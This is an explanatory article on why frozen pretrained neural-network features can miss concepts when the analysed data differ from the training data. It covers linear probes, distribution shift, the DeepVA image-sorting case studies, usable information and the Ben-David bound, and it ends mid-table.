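# Limits of pretrained features when the data being analysed differ from the training data

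## Pretrained features, transfer learning and distribution shift

A pretrained network is a neural network that one group has trained on a large dataset and other people reuse. They pass their own photographs, documents or DNA sequences through it and collect the numbers it produces. These numbers, called features or an embedding, replace the raw data in later tasks such as searching, mapping or predicting. Researchers call this reuse transfer learning, and they call a large network meant to serve many later tasks a foundation model.

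Reusing pretrained features in this way assumes that they capture the property the user cares about, even though the network was trained on other data and usually to answer another question. This assumption can fail when the two sets of data differ too much. *DeepVA* (2020), which presents a tool for sorting images by dragging them around a map, acknowledges this limitation in its own features.

### From pixels to 512 numbers to a prediction

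ResNet-18 is a small image network from the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It was pretrained on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of object and animal.

The code in *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017) shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the middle. With red, green and blue values for each pixel, the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The code first normalises these by subtracting ImageNet's average for each colour and dividing by ImageNet's spread (0.485 and 0.229 for red). Images with a different colour balance, such as X-rays or stained tissue, are therefore off-centre when they reach the network's first layer.

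The first layer slides 64 small filters across the square. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products, so a high sum marks a place where the picture resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers do the same to the grids of sums that earlier layers produce. The grids get smaller and more numerous, going from 64 grids of 56 × 56 values to 128 of 28 × 28, then 256 of 14 × 14, and finally 512 of 7 × 7. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero, because without a step like this a stack of these layers could compute only what a single layer could.

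The network replaces the 49 values in each of the 512 final grids with their average, which reduces the bee image to a list of 512 numbers. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this operation, called global average pooling, and cited as an advantage that the result changes little when an object moves within the frame. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) objects that averaging discards information about where things were in the image.

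In the original network one more layer turns the 512 numbers into 1,000 scores, one per ImageNet category. Chilamkurthy wants to tell ants from bees, so he discards that layer and puts a new one with two outputs in its place. The small model on top of the features is the head. In its simplest form it computes

y = Wz

where z is the list of features and W is a table of weights with one row for each class. The score for "bee" is the first feature times its weight, plus the second times its weight, and so on through all 512, usually with a constant added. The class with the higher score is the prediction.

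Text goes through the same stages. A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token based on the tokens around it. Because texts differ in length, the user has to combine these lists into one, usually again by averaging them. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) does this with hospital records. It uses the average over all tokens of one admission as that admission's features, and a linear head turns them into seven scores, one for each category of diagnosis.

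### Why people reuse networks, and how much they change them

The main reason to start from a pretrained network is a shortage of data. Few people train an image network from scratch because few have a large enough dataset, according to the course notes that Chilamkurthy quotes. He has about 120 training photographs of each of two insects. The weights of ResNet-18 fill a file of about 45 megabytes, so at four bytes each there are more than 11 million of them. About 240 photographs are far too few to train that many weights, though they may well be enough to train the 1,024 weights of a two-class head.

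Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, point out that running a network without training it needs less hardware, and that one set of features can serve several tasks. Using pretrained features also shortens the wait in interactive tools, because the software computes the features once and every later step handles 512 numbers per image instead of 150,528.

What the user does next can leave the network alone or alter it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole predictor as

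f(x) = vᵀg(x; B)

where g is the network with weights B, and v is a linear head. Pretraining supplies a starting value B₀. A linear probe keeps B fixed at B₀ and trains only v, so it works on frozen features. Fine-tuning starts from the same B₀ but trains v and B together, nudging both in many small steps to reduce the error on the new labelled examples.

Fine-tuning differs from a linear probe by more than the count of weights suggests. A linear probe can change how much influence each of the 512 numbers has, but not what the number measures. If two photographs have identical features, every head will give them identical scores, however many labels the user supplies. Fine-tuning can make their features differ, provided their pixels differ.

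Because a linear probe is so limited, it can also be used to test what information the features contain. If a weighted sum of the features can recover a property, the success is mostly due to the features, which is why *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* uses only a linear head. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the use of small classifiers to find which properties can be read from a network's internal representations.

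### Two gaps

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data someone uses it on. A reused network has usually been trained twice, once originally and once by the user, so the data being analysed can differ from the data used in either round.

A pathologist might train a linear probe on the features of a network pretrained on everyday photographs, using 500 labelled tissue slides from her own hospital, and a second hospital might then adopt the resulting classifier. Photographs differ from slides, so there is a gap between the pretraining data and the data being analysed. There is also a gap between the labelled data used for adaptation and the data met later, because the slides come from different hospitals. Labelled slides from the second hospital would help with this second gap, since the pathologist could retrain the probe on slides from both hospitals.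 The features would stay the same because the network is frozen.

The two gaps are easy to confuse in the research literature because "out-of-distribution" usually means unlike the adaptation data, not unlike the pretraining data. Kumar and colleagues use it for test data that differ from the labelled examples, and their account of good features assumes that pretraining covered both kinds of input. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) likewise measures robustness relative to a "reference distribution", the data used in the user's own round of training. Such findings are relevant to moving a model from one hospital to another, but much less relevant to whether a network pretrained on photographs suits images of tissue.

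Chilamkurthy's exercise is an easy test of transfer because its ant and bee images are a small subset of ImageNet, the dataset used for pretraining. Success with them is therefore weak evidence about slides. By contrast, when an analyst labels a few dozen items in order to sort the rest of the same collection, the labelled and unlabelled items differ very little, but the collection may be very different from the network's pretraining data.

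### Inputs, labels and the relation between them

Write x for an input and y for its label. A dataset's joint distribution P(x, y) records how often each input occurs together with each label. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label as a random draw from P(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, instead of a fixed function of x. This allows for label noise, such as two experts grading the same slide differently. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) obtains the standard kinds of shift by changing one factor while holding the factor paired with it fixed.

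In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the distribution of labels given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then receives cartoons of them, which have the same labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

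In label shift, the classes become more or less common, so P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, an illness may become rarer while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people show a certain symptom. In a clinic where half of all patients are ill, someone with the symptom has a 90% chance of being ill. In a clinic where only 5% are ill, the chance is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. A head trained in the first clinic will produce far too many false positives in the second, even though nothing is wrong with the features.

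In concept shift, the relation between input and label, P(y|x), changes even if the distribution of inputs, P(x), does not. ("Concept" here means the rule for labelling. Elsewhere in the subject it means any property that a user wants to sort, find or predict by.) The textbook's examples include the criteria for diagnosing mental illness, which get revised, and the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. Unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift. In the textbook's extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same.

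Real moves mix the three. A second hospital may have another scanner, sicker patients and stricter graders.

All these definitions assume that y answers the same question in both datasets, but the question often changes between pretraining and analysis. Pretraining used ImageNet's categories as labels, or no labels at all, while the user wants to know something else about familiar kinds of pictures. Dive into Deep Learning describes a task that changes from distinguishing cats and dogs to distinguishing white and black animals. The animals are the same, so comparing the two sets of images would reveal no difference, but nothing in the original training depended on whether an animal was white or black.

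Training can even discourage a network from learning features that a new task needs. For example, He and colleagues trained on randomly mirrored and recoloured copies of each photograph, keeping the original label, which favours features that ignore direction and tint. This could be a problem for an ornithologist who wants to sort birds by the way they face. The network may still encode direction, but this needs testing. Belinkov describes cases in which a probe could read a property that the original task never required.

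### Three ways a concept can fail to show

**The features may not contain the concept.** A phone photograph of a street might be 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with a number plate 100 pixels wide. After the photograph is shrunk for ResNet-18, the plate is fewer than nine pixels wide, and neither a new head nor fine-tuning at that image size can make it readable. Information can also be lost later, when the network averages each 7 × 7 grid, but then it is still present in the grid before averaging.

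Pretrained features may contain the information a user needs but make it hard to read out. Suppose one feature is 1 when the left sock in a picture is black and 0 when it is white, and a second feature does the same for the right sock. The user wants to find matching pairs. A linear head computes a × left + b × right and calls anything above a threshold t a match. Two white socks score 0, so t must be below 0. The two mismatched pairs score a and b, so both of these must be below t. But then two black socks score a + b, which is lower still, and the head rejects them. The two features together show whether the socks match, but no choice of weights and threshold lets a linear head identify every pair correctly. Datta and colleagues list other obstacles: the signal may be spread over many tokens, held in the middle layers, diluted by pooling or poorly separated in the final features.

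**The relevant signal may be present but outweighed.** Suppose someone wants to arrange a family album by who is smiling, and 40 of the 512 features change by one unit between indoor and outdoor pictures, while two change by one unit with a smile. A difference in setting then adds 40 to the squared distance between two pictures, and a difference in smiling adds 2. A map that treats all features equally will show an indoor cluster and an outdoor cluster, with smiles scattered through both. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem for analyses that use the share of variance a signal explains as a proxy for its importance.

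To tell these apart, the user needs some labelled examples, with part of them held back for checking. The first test is a linear probe. If it detects the smiles while the map does not, something else is outweighing them, and changing the weights of the features may be enough to fix the problem. If the probe fails, the user can try a small nonlinear head, another layer of the network, or another way of pooling, such as taking each feature's maximum instead of its average. If any of these works, the concept was present but hard to read out. If they all fail, the user can train a model directly on the raw inputs for comparison. The features have probably lost the concept if that model succeeds. If it also fails, the inputs may never have contained the concept, or the labels may be too few or too noisy.

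*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses the performance gap between a fine-tuned network and a linear probe on frozen features to measure how much still had to be learned. That gap alone cannot distinguish a concept that is absent from the features from one that is present but badly arranged, because fine-tuning can fix both. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a finer measure of difficulty. They count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. This count rises when the probe must be large or needs many examples, even if its final accuracy is the same.

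Probes can mislead whether they succeed or fail. A flexible head may memorise its examples, and one control that Belinkov describes is to train the same head on random labels and see how well it does. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds that high accuracy may come from the network's architecture or from information already plain in the input, rather than from pretraining. That matters to a researcher studying what pretraining teaches, but not to an analyst who only wants her pictures sorted. Failure is harder to interpret. A probe with 512 weights and 20 labelled examples can miss a concept that 500 examples would have exposed. Nobody can try every possible head, so a finding that the concept is absent is always provisional.

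## Case studies of an analyst working with frozen image features

*DeepVA*, by Yali Bian, John Wenskovitch and Chris North, uses pretrained features for a task that has no fixed set of labels. An analyst looks at a map of images and drags a few of them to new positions, and the software infers from those moves which features to emphasise. Researchers call this way of steering a model semantic interaction. It spares the analyst from having to translate a concept such as "deer with antlers" into settings. This is useful with ResNet-18 because its 512 features have no names, so a panel of sliders for them would be of little use by itself.

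Earlier tools of this kind used simple, hand-designed features. Bian and his co-authors expected a deep network's features to match an analyst's ideas more closely, so the analyst would need fewer moves.

### How moving an image changes the weights

The software passes each image through ResNet-18 once and stores its features. It then measures how different two images i and j are with a weighted distance:

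D_w(x_i, x_j) = √( Σ_k w_k (x_ik − x_jk)² )

Here x_ik is the value of feature k for image i, and w_k is the weight of that feature. All the weights start at 1. Raising a weight makes differences in that feature count more, and a weight of 0 removes the feature.

To draw the map, the software uses weighted multidimensional scaling (WMDS). This method gives every image a position y on the plane and adjusts the positions until distances on the map match the weighted distances as closely as possible. In symbols, it minimises

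Σ_{i<j} ( ‖y_i − y_j‖ − D_w(x_i, x_j) )²

With 100 images, the sum runs over 4,950 pairs. A flat map can rarely match all their distances, so it is a compromise. For example, four images that are equally far from one another would have to sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, which is not flat. Only the distances on the map have meaning, so rotating or flipping it doesn't change what it shows.

The analyst now drags some images closer together if she considers them alike, or further apart if she does not, and clicks "Update". Inverse WMDS then takes the positions of the moved images as given and searches for the weights that fit them best. The software uses these weights to redraw the entire map, including the images she didn't move, and she can start another round. She can also move a single feature's slider to see how the map changes.

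For example, suppose three images have two features each, with values A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The analyst puts A and B on the same spot and C one unit away, so the target distances are 0 (A to B), 1 (A to C) and 1 (B to C). With both feature weights at 1, the actual distances are 1, 1 and 1.41, and the squared errors add up to 1.17. With the first weight at 0, the distances match the targets exactly, so inverse WMDS discards the first feature and keeps the second.

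Leman, House and colleagues (2013), in *Visual to Parametric Interaction (V2PI)*, demonstrated the method on a table with named columns. The table described 25 American cities by ten real variables, including latitude, longitude, income and house prices, and by 20 columns of random numbers. With equal weights, the map did not resemble the cities' geography. The researchers then dragged five cities (Seattle, Los Angeles, Houston, Miami and New York) roughly to their geographic positions. Inverse WMDS gave 0.47 of the total weight to latitude and 0.52 to longitude, leaving 0.01 for the other 28 columns, and the redrawn map placed the cities close to their true locations. When the researchers instead pulled three college towns away from New York and Washington, most of the weight went to voting (0.62) and to the share of adults who had finished high school (0.22).

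This worked so well partly because latitude and longitude were already separate columns in the table. ResNet-18 was not designed with a feature for antlers, so the analyst has to rely on pretraining having produced something close to one.

### Three kinds of feature, three concepts

The nine case studies in *DeepVA* pair each of three feature sets with each of three concepts. The simplest set comes from a colour histogram, which counts how often each intensity of red, green and blue occurs in an image and ignores shapes. The second comes from SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a hand-designed method that describes small local patterns. The third is the output of a frozen ResNet-18. Each set has 512 numbers per image, so none has an advantage from being larger.

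The three concepts range from plain to subtle. For "ground", the analyst had to separate 50 images of green ground from 50 of blue sky or sea. For "deer", she had to separate 50 images of deer from 50 of birds, with trees behind both so that the scenery alone would not distinguish them. For "antlers", she had 50 images of deer with antlers and 50 of deer without. All the images came from STL-10, a public collection of 96×96-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

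The researchers did the sorting themselves. They moved image groups of various sizes until the remaining images were in the right places or the researchers gave up. They counted each movement of an image or a slider as one interaction.

| Features | Ground or sky/sea | Deer or bird | Antlers or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Completed | Completed, after moving six images and testing a few sliders | Completed |
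| SIFT | Mostly completed, with more than 30 interactions | Mostly completed, with more than 30 interactions | Not completed |
| Colour histogram | Completed, with fewer interactions than SIFT | Abandoned | Not completed |

ResNet-18 needed the fewest interactions for every concept. Even its hardest concept, antlers, took fewer interactions than ground did with the colour histogram or deer did with SIFT.

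The three attempts at "deer" show where the differences came from. With SIFT features, deer and birds were scattered across the first map. The researchers moved three deer to one corner and three birds to the opposite corner, then moved six more images. This drew the deer together, but birds sitting in trees stayed among them because branches and antlers have similar local patterns. With colour histograms, the first six moves left images grouped by colour, and six more made the map worse by heaping nearly all the images in the middle.

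ResNet-18 features clearly separated deer from birds before anyone moved an image. The six moves tidied up a separation that came from pretraining. This is good evidence for the features, but much weaker evidence about whether dragging images can convey a concept that the first map does not show. The antler task is a better test of this second question.

These case studies were also not controlled experiments. The people who moved the images had designed the tool, knew which result they expected, and judged by eye when a map was good enough. A different analyst might have stopped sooner or given up later.

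Han, Faust and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable interactive projections of images*, later ran the same loop on frozen ResNet-18 features, with a program in place of the analyst. For each class, the program picked a few images at random, moved them to one spot and put other classes a fixed distance away. The researchers scored the redrawn map using a, an image's average distance to its own class, and b, its average distance to the nearest other class. The usual silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. They doubled it, so that an image twice as far from the other class as from its own scores 1, which they considered ideal for a map that people have to read.

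In a test with 300 photographs of horses, geese, eagles, sharks and snakes, moving five images per class was enough to produce a map that scored 0.91. Moving more than five to ten per class added little. The loop therefore works even without a person who hopes it will succeed, at least for kinds of animal, which are close to what ResNet-18 learned to distinguish in training.

### The feature that tracked antlers

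In each of the three ResNet-18 studies, Bian and his co-authors found a single feature that followed the concept: number 184 for ground, number 10 for deer and number 244 for antlers. For deer, inverse WMDS had raised the weights of at least three features, and the researchers tried each one's slider before choosing number 10. When they set the weight of number 244 to its maximum, the deer images formed a line ordered by how much antler each deer had. They also compared the nine deer with the highest values of this feature to the nine with the lowest, and concluded that a high value implies antlers.

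This result is striking for a network with no category for antlers, but it is less certain than it looks because the best of 512 features will look good partly by luck. If the features were unrelated to antlers and to one another, the best one would still rank an antlered deer above an antlerless one in about two-thirds of all pairs, given 50 of each. An orderly line of deer is better than that. However, *DeepVA* tests feature 244 on the same photographs that led to its discovery, although photographs of other deer would have made a stronger test, and it does not report how many deer were out of place.

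The ordering also does not prove that feature 244 responds to the antlers themselves. If the antlered deer in the set faced the camera more often, a feature that responded to that pose could produce a similar ordering. The distinction does not matter to an analyst who only wants to sort these 100 photographs, but it would if she used the feature on photographs from somewhere else.

### A warning that the case studies did not test

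In *DeepVA*, Bian et al. acknowledge that the network's features might miss the concepts users are interested in if the users' images differ too much from the pretraining data. They therefore call for research on interactively retraining the network to shift it towards those concepts.

Their own images, from STL-10, were a poor test of this danger. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, every image in STL-10 came from labelled examples on ImageNet, which was also used to train ResNet-18. Some of the birds may even have been among the network's training images.

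The categories used to train ResNet-18 did not include "deer", although the very large full ImageNet database contains photographs of them. ResNet-18 learned only from a 1,000-category subset, which Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* describes as the most commonly used. *RNNPool* (2020), which presents a way of running image networks on devices with little memory, therefore had to take its deer photographs from the full database. The subset does include ibex and gazelle, as ImageNet's *browse synsets* page shows. Learning to tell such animals from others plausibly favours features that respond to horns, and these features could also work for antlers.

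The case studies tested whether frozen features can support a label that the network never learned, on a familiar kind of photograph. The features could do so for "deer" and, it seems, for "antlers". The photographs differed little from the training photographs except in size, at 96 pixels instead of the 224 that ResNet-18 expects. The nine studies provide no evidence about X-rays, satellite images or tissue slides.

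Han and colleagues worked with plant scientists to study 60 photographs of edamame pods, a subject somewhat further from the training data. Twenty pods were ready to harvest, 20 were late to harvest and 20 were diseased. The first map did not separate the three conditions. After the researchers dragged a few pods into three groups, the redrawn map showed three main clusters that matched the pods' true condition.

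The researchers then sorted the same photographs by the number of seeds in each pod, a property nobody had in mind when taking the pictures. The pods lined up from one seed to three, except for two three-seed pods that landed near the two-seed pods. To see why, the researchers traced the weighted features back to the pixels that contributed most to them. In the misplaced pods, either a disease spot dominated or the outline lacked the usual three bulges.

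Freezing the features made it easy to switch from ripeness to seed count, because only the weights on those features changed and the analyst could change them back. However, the pods provide limited evidence about distribution shift because their images differ only modestly from those in STL-10. They are still ordinary colour photographs of a familiar sort of object, and both discoloured skin and a bulging outline are easy to see.

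### What reweighting cannot do

Open and closed mouths have been harder to separate than kinds of animal. Han and colleagues tried with five kinds of animal and five or six photographs of each. They dragged an open-mouthed snake, shark and eagle away from a closed-mouthed one of each, and the new map grouped all the open-mouthed animals together, including two sharks they had not moved. But in *ImageSI* (Lin, Faust and North, 2024), which used 40 photographs of sharks and snakes, reweighting never scored much above 0.3 on the scale where kinds of animal had reached 0.91. An image that scores 0.3 is only about 18% further from the other class than from its own, compared with about 83% for one that scores 0.91.

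ResNet-18 may not register mouths, but the way the weighted distance is calculated allows several other explanations.

The conclusion would be right if an open-mouthed shark and a closed-mouthed shark had identical features. Every difference x_ik − x_jk would then be 0, and multiplying it by any weight would still give 0, so the two sharks would occupy the same point whatever the analyst did.

Now suppose that the network does register the mouth, but faintly. One feature changes by 0.1 when the mouth opens, and another changes by 1.0 between a shark and a snake. The distance formula squares these differences, so the mouth contributes 0.01 and the species 1. The mouth feature needs 100 times the weight of the species feature just to count equally. (In the version of the formula that Han and colleagues use, the software multiplies each feature by its weight before squaring, so a factor of ten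 is enough.)

A weight that large is possible, but it also enlarges the noise in the feature. Suppose lighting and camera angle make the mouth feature vary by 0.05 among photographs of closed-mouthed sharks. Before the change, this variation was negligible next to a species difference of 1.0. Afterwards, it has the same effect as a difference of 0.5. The mouth signal is still only twice as large as the noise, because the weight scales both equally. The analyst would see a blurred separation at best, even though the features contain the concept.

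A third possibility involves no faintness or noise at all. Suppose that opening the mouth raises two features by 1 each, which is a step of (1, 1), while going from a snake to a shark raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, a step of (1, −1). Starting from a closed-mouthed snake at (0, 0), the four kinds of image have these values:

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
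| Closed-mouthed snake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed-mouthed shark | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Open-mouthed snake | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Open-mouthed shark | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The squared distance between two sharks that differ only in the mouth is w₁ × 1² + w₂ × 1² = w₁ + w₂. The squared distance between two open-mouthed animals that differ only in species is w₁ × 1² + w₂ × (−1)², which is also w₁ + w₂. The two distances are equal for every choice of weights, so the analyst cannot make the mouth matter more than the species by changing the weights.

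Yet the sum of the two features, shown in the last column of the table, does separate the mouths. It is 2 for every open mouth and 0 for every closed one, because the species cancels out. A linear probe can compute this sum, and so can a general linear map, which replaces the original features with mixtures of them before measuring distances. WMDS with one weight per feature can only stretch or shrink along the directions that the network happens to use. The concept an analyst has in mind need not lie along one of these directions, so feature 244 may have been a fortunate case.

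One reason these tools do not learn a general linear map is the number of values they would have to learn. A distance that allows for every mixture of 512 features has 131,328 separate weights, while an analyst moves perhaps a dozen images.

Even 512 weights are a lot to fit from the six images in the "deer" study, which have only 15 distances between them. An analyst would have to move 33 images before the distances outnumbered the weights. With fewer images, many different sets of weights can fit her layout about equally well, and the set that the software finds may depend on a coincidence, such as all three deer standing on grass. Leman and colleagues still recovered latitude and longitude with ten distances and 30 weights, helped by the rule that the weights must add up to 1 and by two columns that fitted the layout almost exactly. Where no single feature fits so well, a poor map may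 mean only that the analyst has moved too few images.

A failed attempt at reweighting therefore does not show that the concept is absent from the features. It was absent only in the example of the identical sharks. The poor score for open mouths is compatible with all of these explanations, and the analyst cannot tell from the map alone which applies. The two groups of photographs she has already sorted can provide labels for a linear probe, which is worth trying before she retrains the network itself. *DeepSI* (2023) retrains the network for text, and *ImageSI* does so for images.

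## Theory of what a frozen representation can lose

The two sharks with identical features, which no weighting could separate, illustrate a general result in information theory, the data processing inequality. Write X for the input, Y for its label and t for any fixed calculation, such as a pretrained network. Then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Features therefore cannot hold more information about a label than the input does. They can hold less, and no head can restore the difference, because a head works only from the features.

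Suppose 100 images share one feature vector and 70 of them belong to class A. Any head must assign all 100 to the same class, so it can be right for at most 70 of them. If the head outputs probabilities instead, its best prediction is a 70% chance of A, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each image.

Features can lose information even when the analysis data come from the same source as the pretraining data. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) trained a network to pick the likelier of two classes after compressing each input into one noisy number. That task depends only on whether a class's probability is above or below 50%, so training did little to make the network distinguish a 60% case from a 90% case. A new head was then trained to predict the probabilities from the frozen number. Its extra loss closely matched the information about the label that the number lacked.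 Fine-tuning the network on the same data did better, so the inputs contained the missing information.

### Identical features are rare

In practice, different inputs seldom produce the same feature vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a common type of language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means that some weight settings are exceptions, but random starting weights have zero probability of being one of them, and ordinary training does not lead to one. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same vector. They could also rebuild a text exactly from the vectors of all its tokens.

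The proof requires every operation in the network to be smooth, so it does not cover ResNet-18, which uses a non-smooth operation that sets negative values to zero. ResNet-18 also reduces each image from 150,528 numbers to 512, so many possible images must share the same features, although two different photographs in one collection rarely will.

If the vectors are distinct, the 70% ceiling no longer applies, but this may not help the analyst. A lookup table that stores all 100 vectors with their labels gets every one of those images right but cannot label a new one. An analyst with a few dozen labels needs a rule simple enough to learn from them, and such a rule may be unable to use most of the information in the features.

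Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, think features should mainly put information into a form that a simple head can use. They therefore consider mutual information the wrong measure of a representation, because the easiest way to maximise it is to pass on the raw input unchanged.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a measure. The user first chooses a set V of permitted heads, such as all linear heads that output probabilities. The uncertainty that remains after the best of them has received the input is

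H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

where f[x](y) is the probability that head f gives to the correct label y after receiving x. With logarithms in base 2, a head that always gives the correct label a probability of 50% scores one bit per item, and a head that always gives it 100% scores zero. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for heads that receive no input and can rely only on how common each label is. Usable information is the difference:

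I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. For some linear heads that predict a number, it equals the variance of the target multiplied by R², the share of that variance the head explains.

In the matching-socks example described earlier, mutual information and usable information can differ by a full bit. The two colour features determine whether a pair matches, so they carry one bit of mutual information about the match if all four combinations of black and white socks are equally common. But the best logistic linear head predicts a 50% chance of a match for every pair, so the usable information is zero. Adding a third feature that is 1 when the socks match and 0 when they do not raises the usable information to one bit. It adds no mutual information because it is a function of the other two features.

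Processing can thus create usable information, which explains how pretrained features can help despite the data processing inequality. Xu and his co-authors compare this to decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text may determine each other completely, but a reader can use only the plain text.

Processing can also destroy usable information. The average redness of a photograph is a weighted sum of its pixel values, so a linear head on the raw pixels can read it exactly. A network that learned to give recoloured copies the same label may encode redness in a way that a linear head can't separate from other properties, or remove it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way may hold plenty of total information about it but little usable information.

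The number of labels matters too. With N labelled examples, the user can only estimate usable information, and Xu and colleagues show that with high probability the estimate is off by at most

4R_N + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

Here B limits how large the logarithm of a predicted probability can be, and the confidence level is 1 − 2δ. R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the permitted heads can fit random noise. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the possible error takes about four times as many labels. A more flexible set of heads may extract more from the features, but it needs more labels because its R_N is larger.

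*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work from a single label to whole datasets. Its measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from the data. In the researchers' experiments, epiplexity correlated with performance on new kinds of data. They caution that it does not measure whether the learned structure is relevant to any particular task, which an analyst studying one concept needs to know.

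### The Ben-David bound

Usable information describes one distribution at a time. To use a head from one hospital at another, a pathologist also needs to know how its error could change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit for tasks with two classes. They call the domain with labels the source, S, and the new domain the target, T. With probability at least 1 − δ, every head h in a class H satisfies

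ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4 √((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The left side, ε_T(h), is the share of target items that the head gets wrong. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error on the source, which the user can estimate from labelled data.

The divergence d(S, T) compares how often heads disagree in the two domains. Any two heads from the class give different answers on some share of source items and some share of target items. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of heads. If two heads disagree on 4% of source slides and 30% of target slides, d is at least 0.52 and adds at least 0.26 to the bound. Estimating d requires no labels. Researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source items from target items, and the more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence.

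The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from only m unlabelled items per domain. D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of heads is, and it equals 513 for linear heads with 512 features and a constant. With 10,000 slides from each hospital and 95% confidence, this term is about 4, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would require more than 100 million slides from each hospital. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate.

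Finally, λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any single head in the class can reach. If λ is large, no head works well in both domains, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good head for the target. Measuring λ requires labels from the target.

For example, suppose the features record only whether a slide is dark or light, and half the slides at each hospital are dark. At hospital A the dark slides show tumours, while at hospital B the light ones do. The divergence is zero because the features have the same distribution at both hospitals. But a head that makes no errors at A gets every slide wrong at B, and λ is 1. Comparing unlabelled slides would not have revealed the problem. If the features also recorded the shape of cell nuclei, and the same shapes indicated tumours at both hospitals, λ could fall to zero.

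So λ depends on the representation as well as the data. An earlier version of this work, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and several of the same colleagues, framed the problem around the choice of features. Some later methods lower the divergence by training a network to make the two domains' features look alike. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that this may not help, citing a finding that the best joint error was much higher on features aligned this way than on those of a pretrained ResNet-50.

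Features can retain a concept even when λ is large. In the example of dark and light slides, a head trained at hospital B would make no errors there. To check whether the concept remains, a researcher can train one probe on familiar data and another on the new data, then compare them on the new data. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) made this comparison for networks that control robots, using linear probes to predict the position of the object the robot was handling. The results suggest that in altered scenes the information was still accessible but arranged differently.

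If the probe trained on the new data also does badly, the features may still not be the cause. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 after a shift in the data. The network might have represented the new inputs less well, or those inputs might have carried less information about that quantity.

### Pretraining on a task can still drop its features

The Ben-David bound takes the features as given. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025, revised February 2026) ask how pretraining leaves out useful features. They consider a case that should favour reuse, in which the pretraining data are unlimited and already include the user's task.

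One explanation for why a frozen representation can lack useful features is sparsity bias. Training tends to keep a feature only if adding it to the existing features further reduces the training error. A feature that duplicates others on the pretraining data doesn't reduce the error further, so training tends not to keep it, even if a later task depends on it.

In their counterexample, a network can learn two features, and only four combinations of values occur. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are always positive, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) are always negative. Pretraining mixes four tasks that contain these points in different proportions. The weights in this table are one possible choice:

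| Task | Weight in mixture | (1, 0), positive | (−1, 0), positive | (0, 1), negative | (0, −1), negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Whole mixture | 1.0 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

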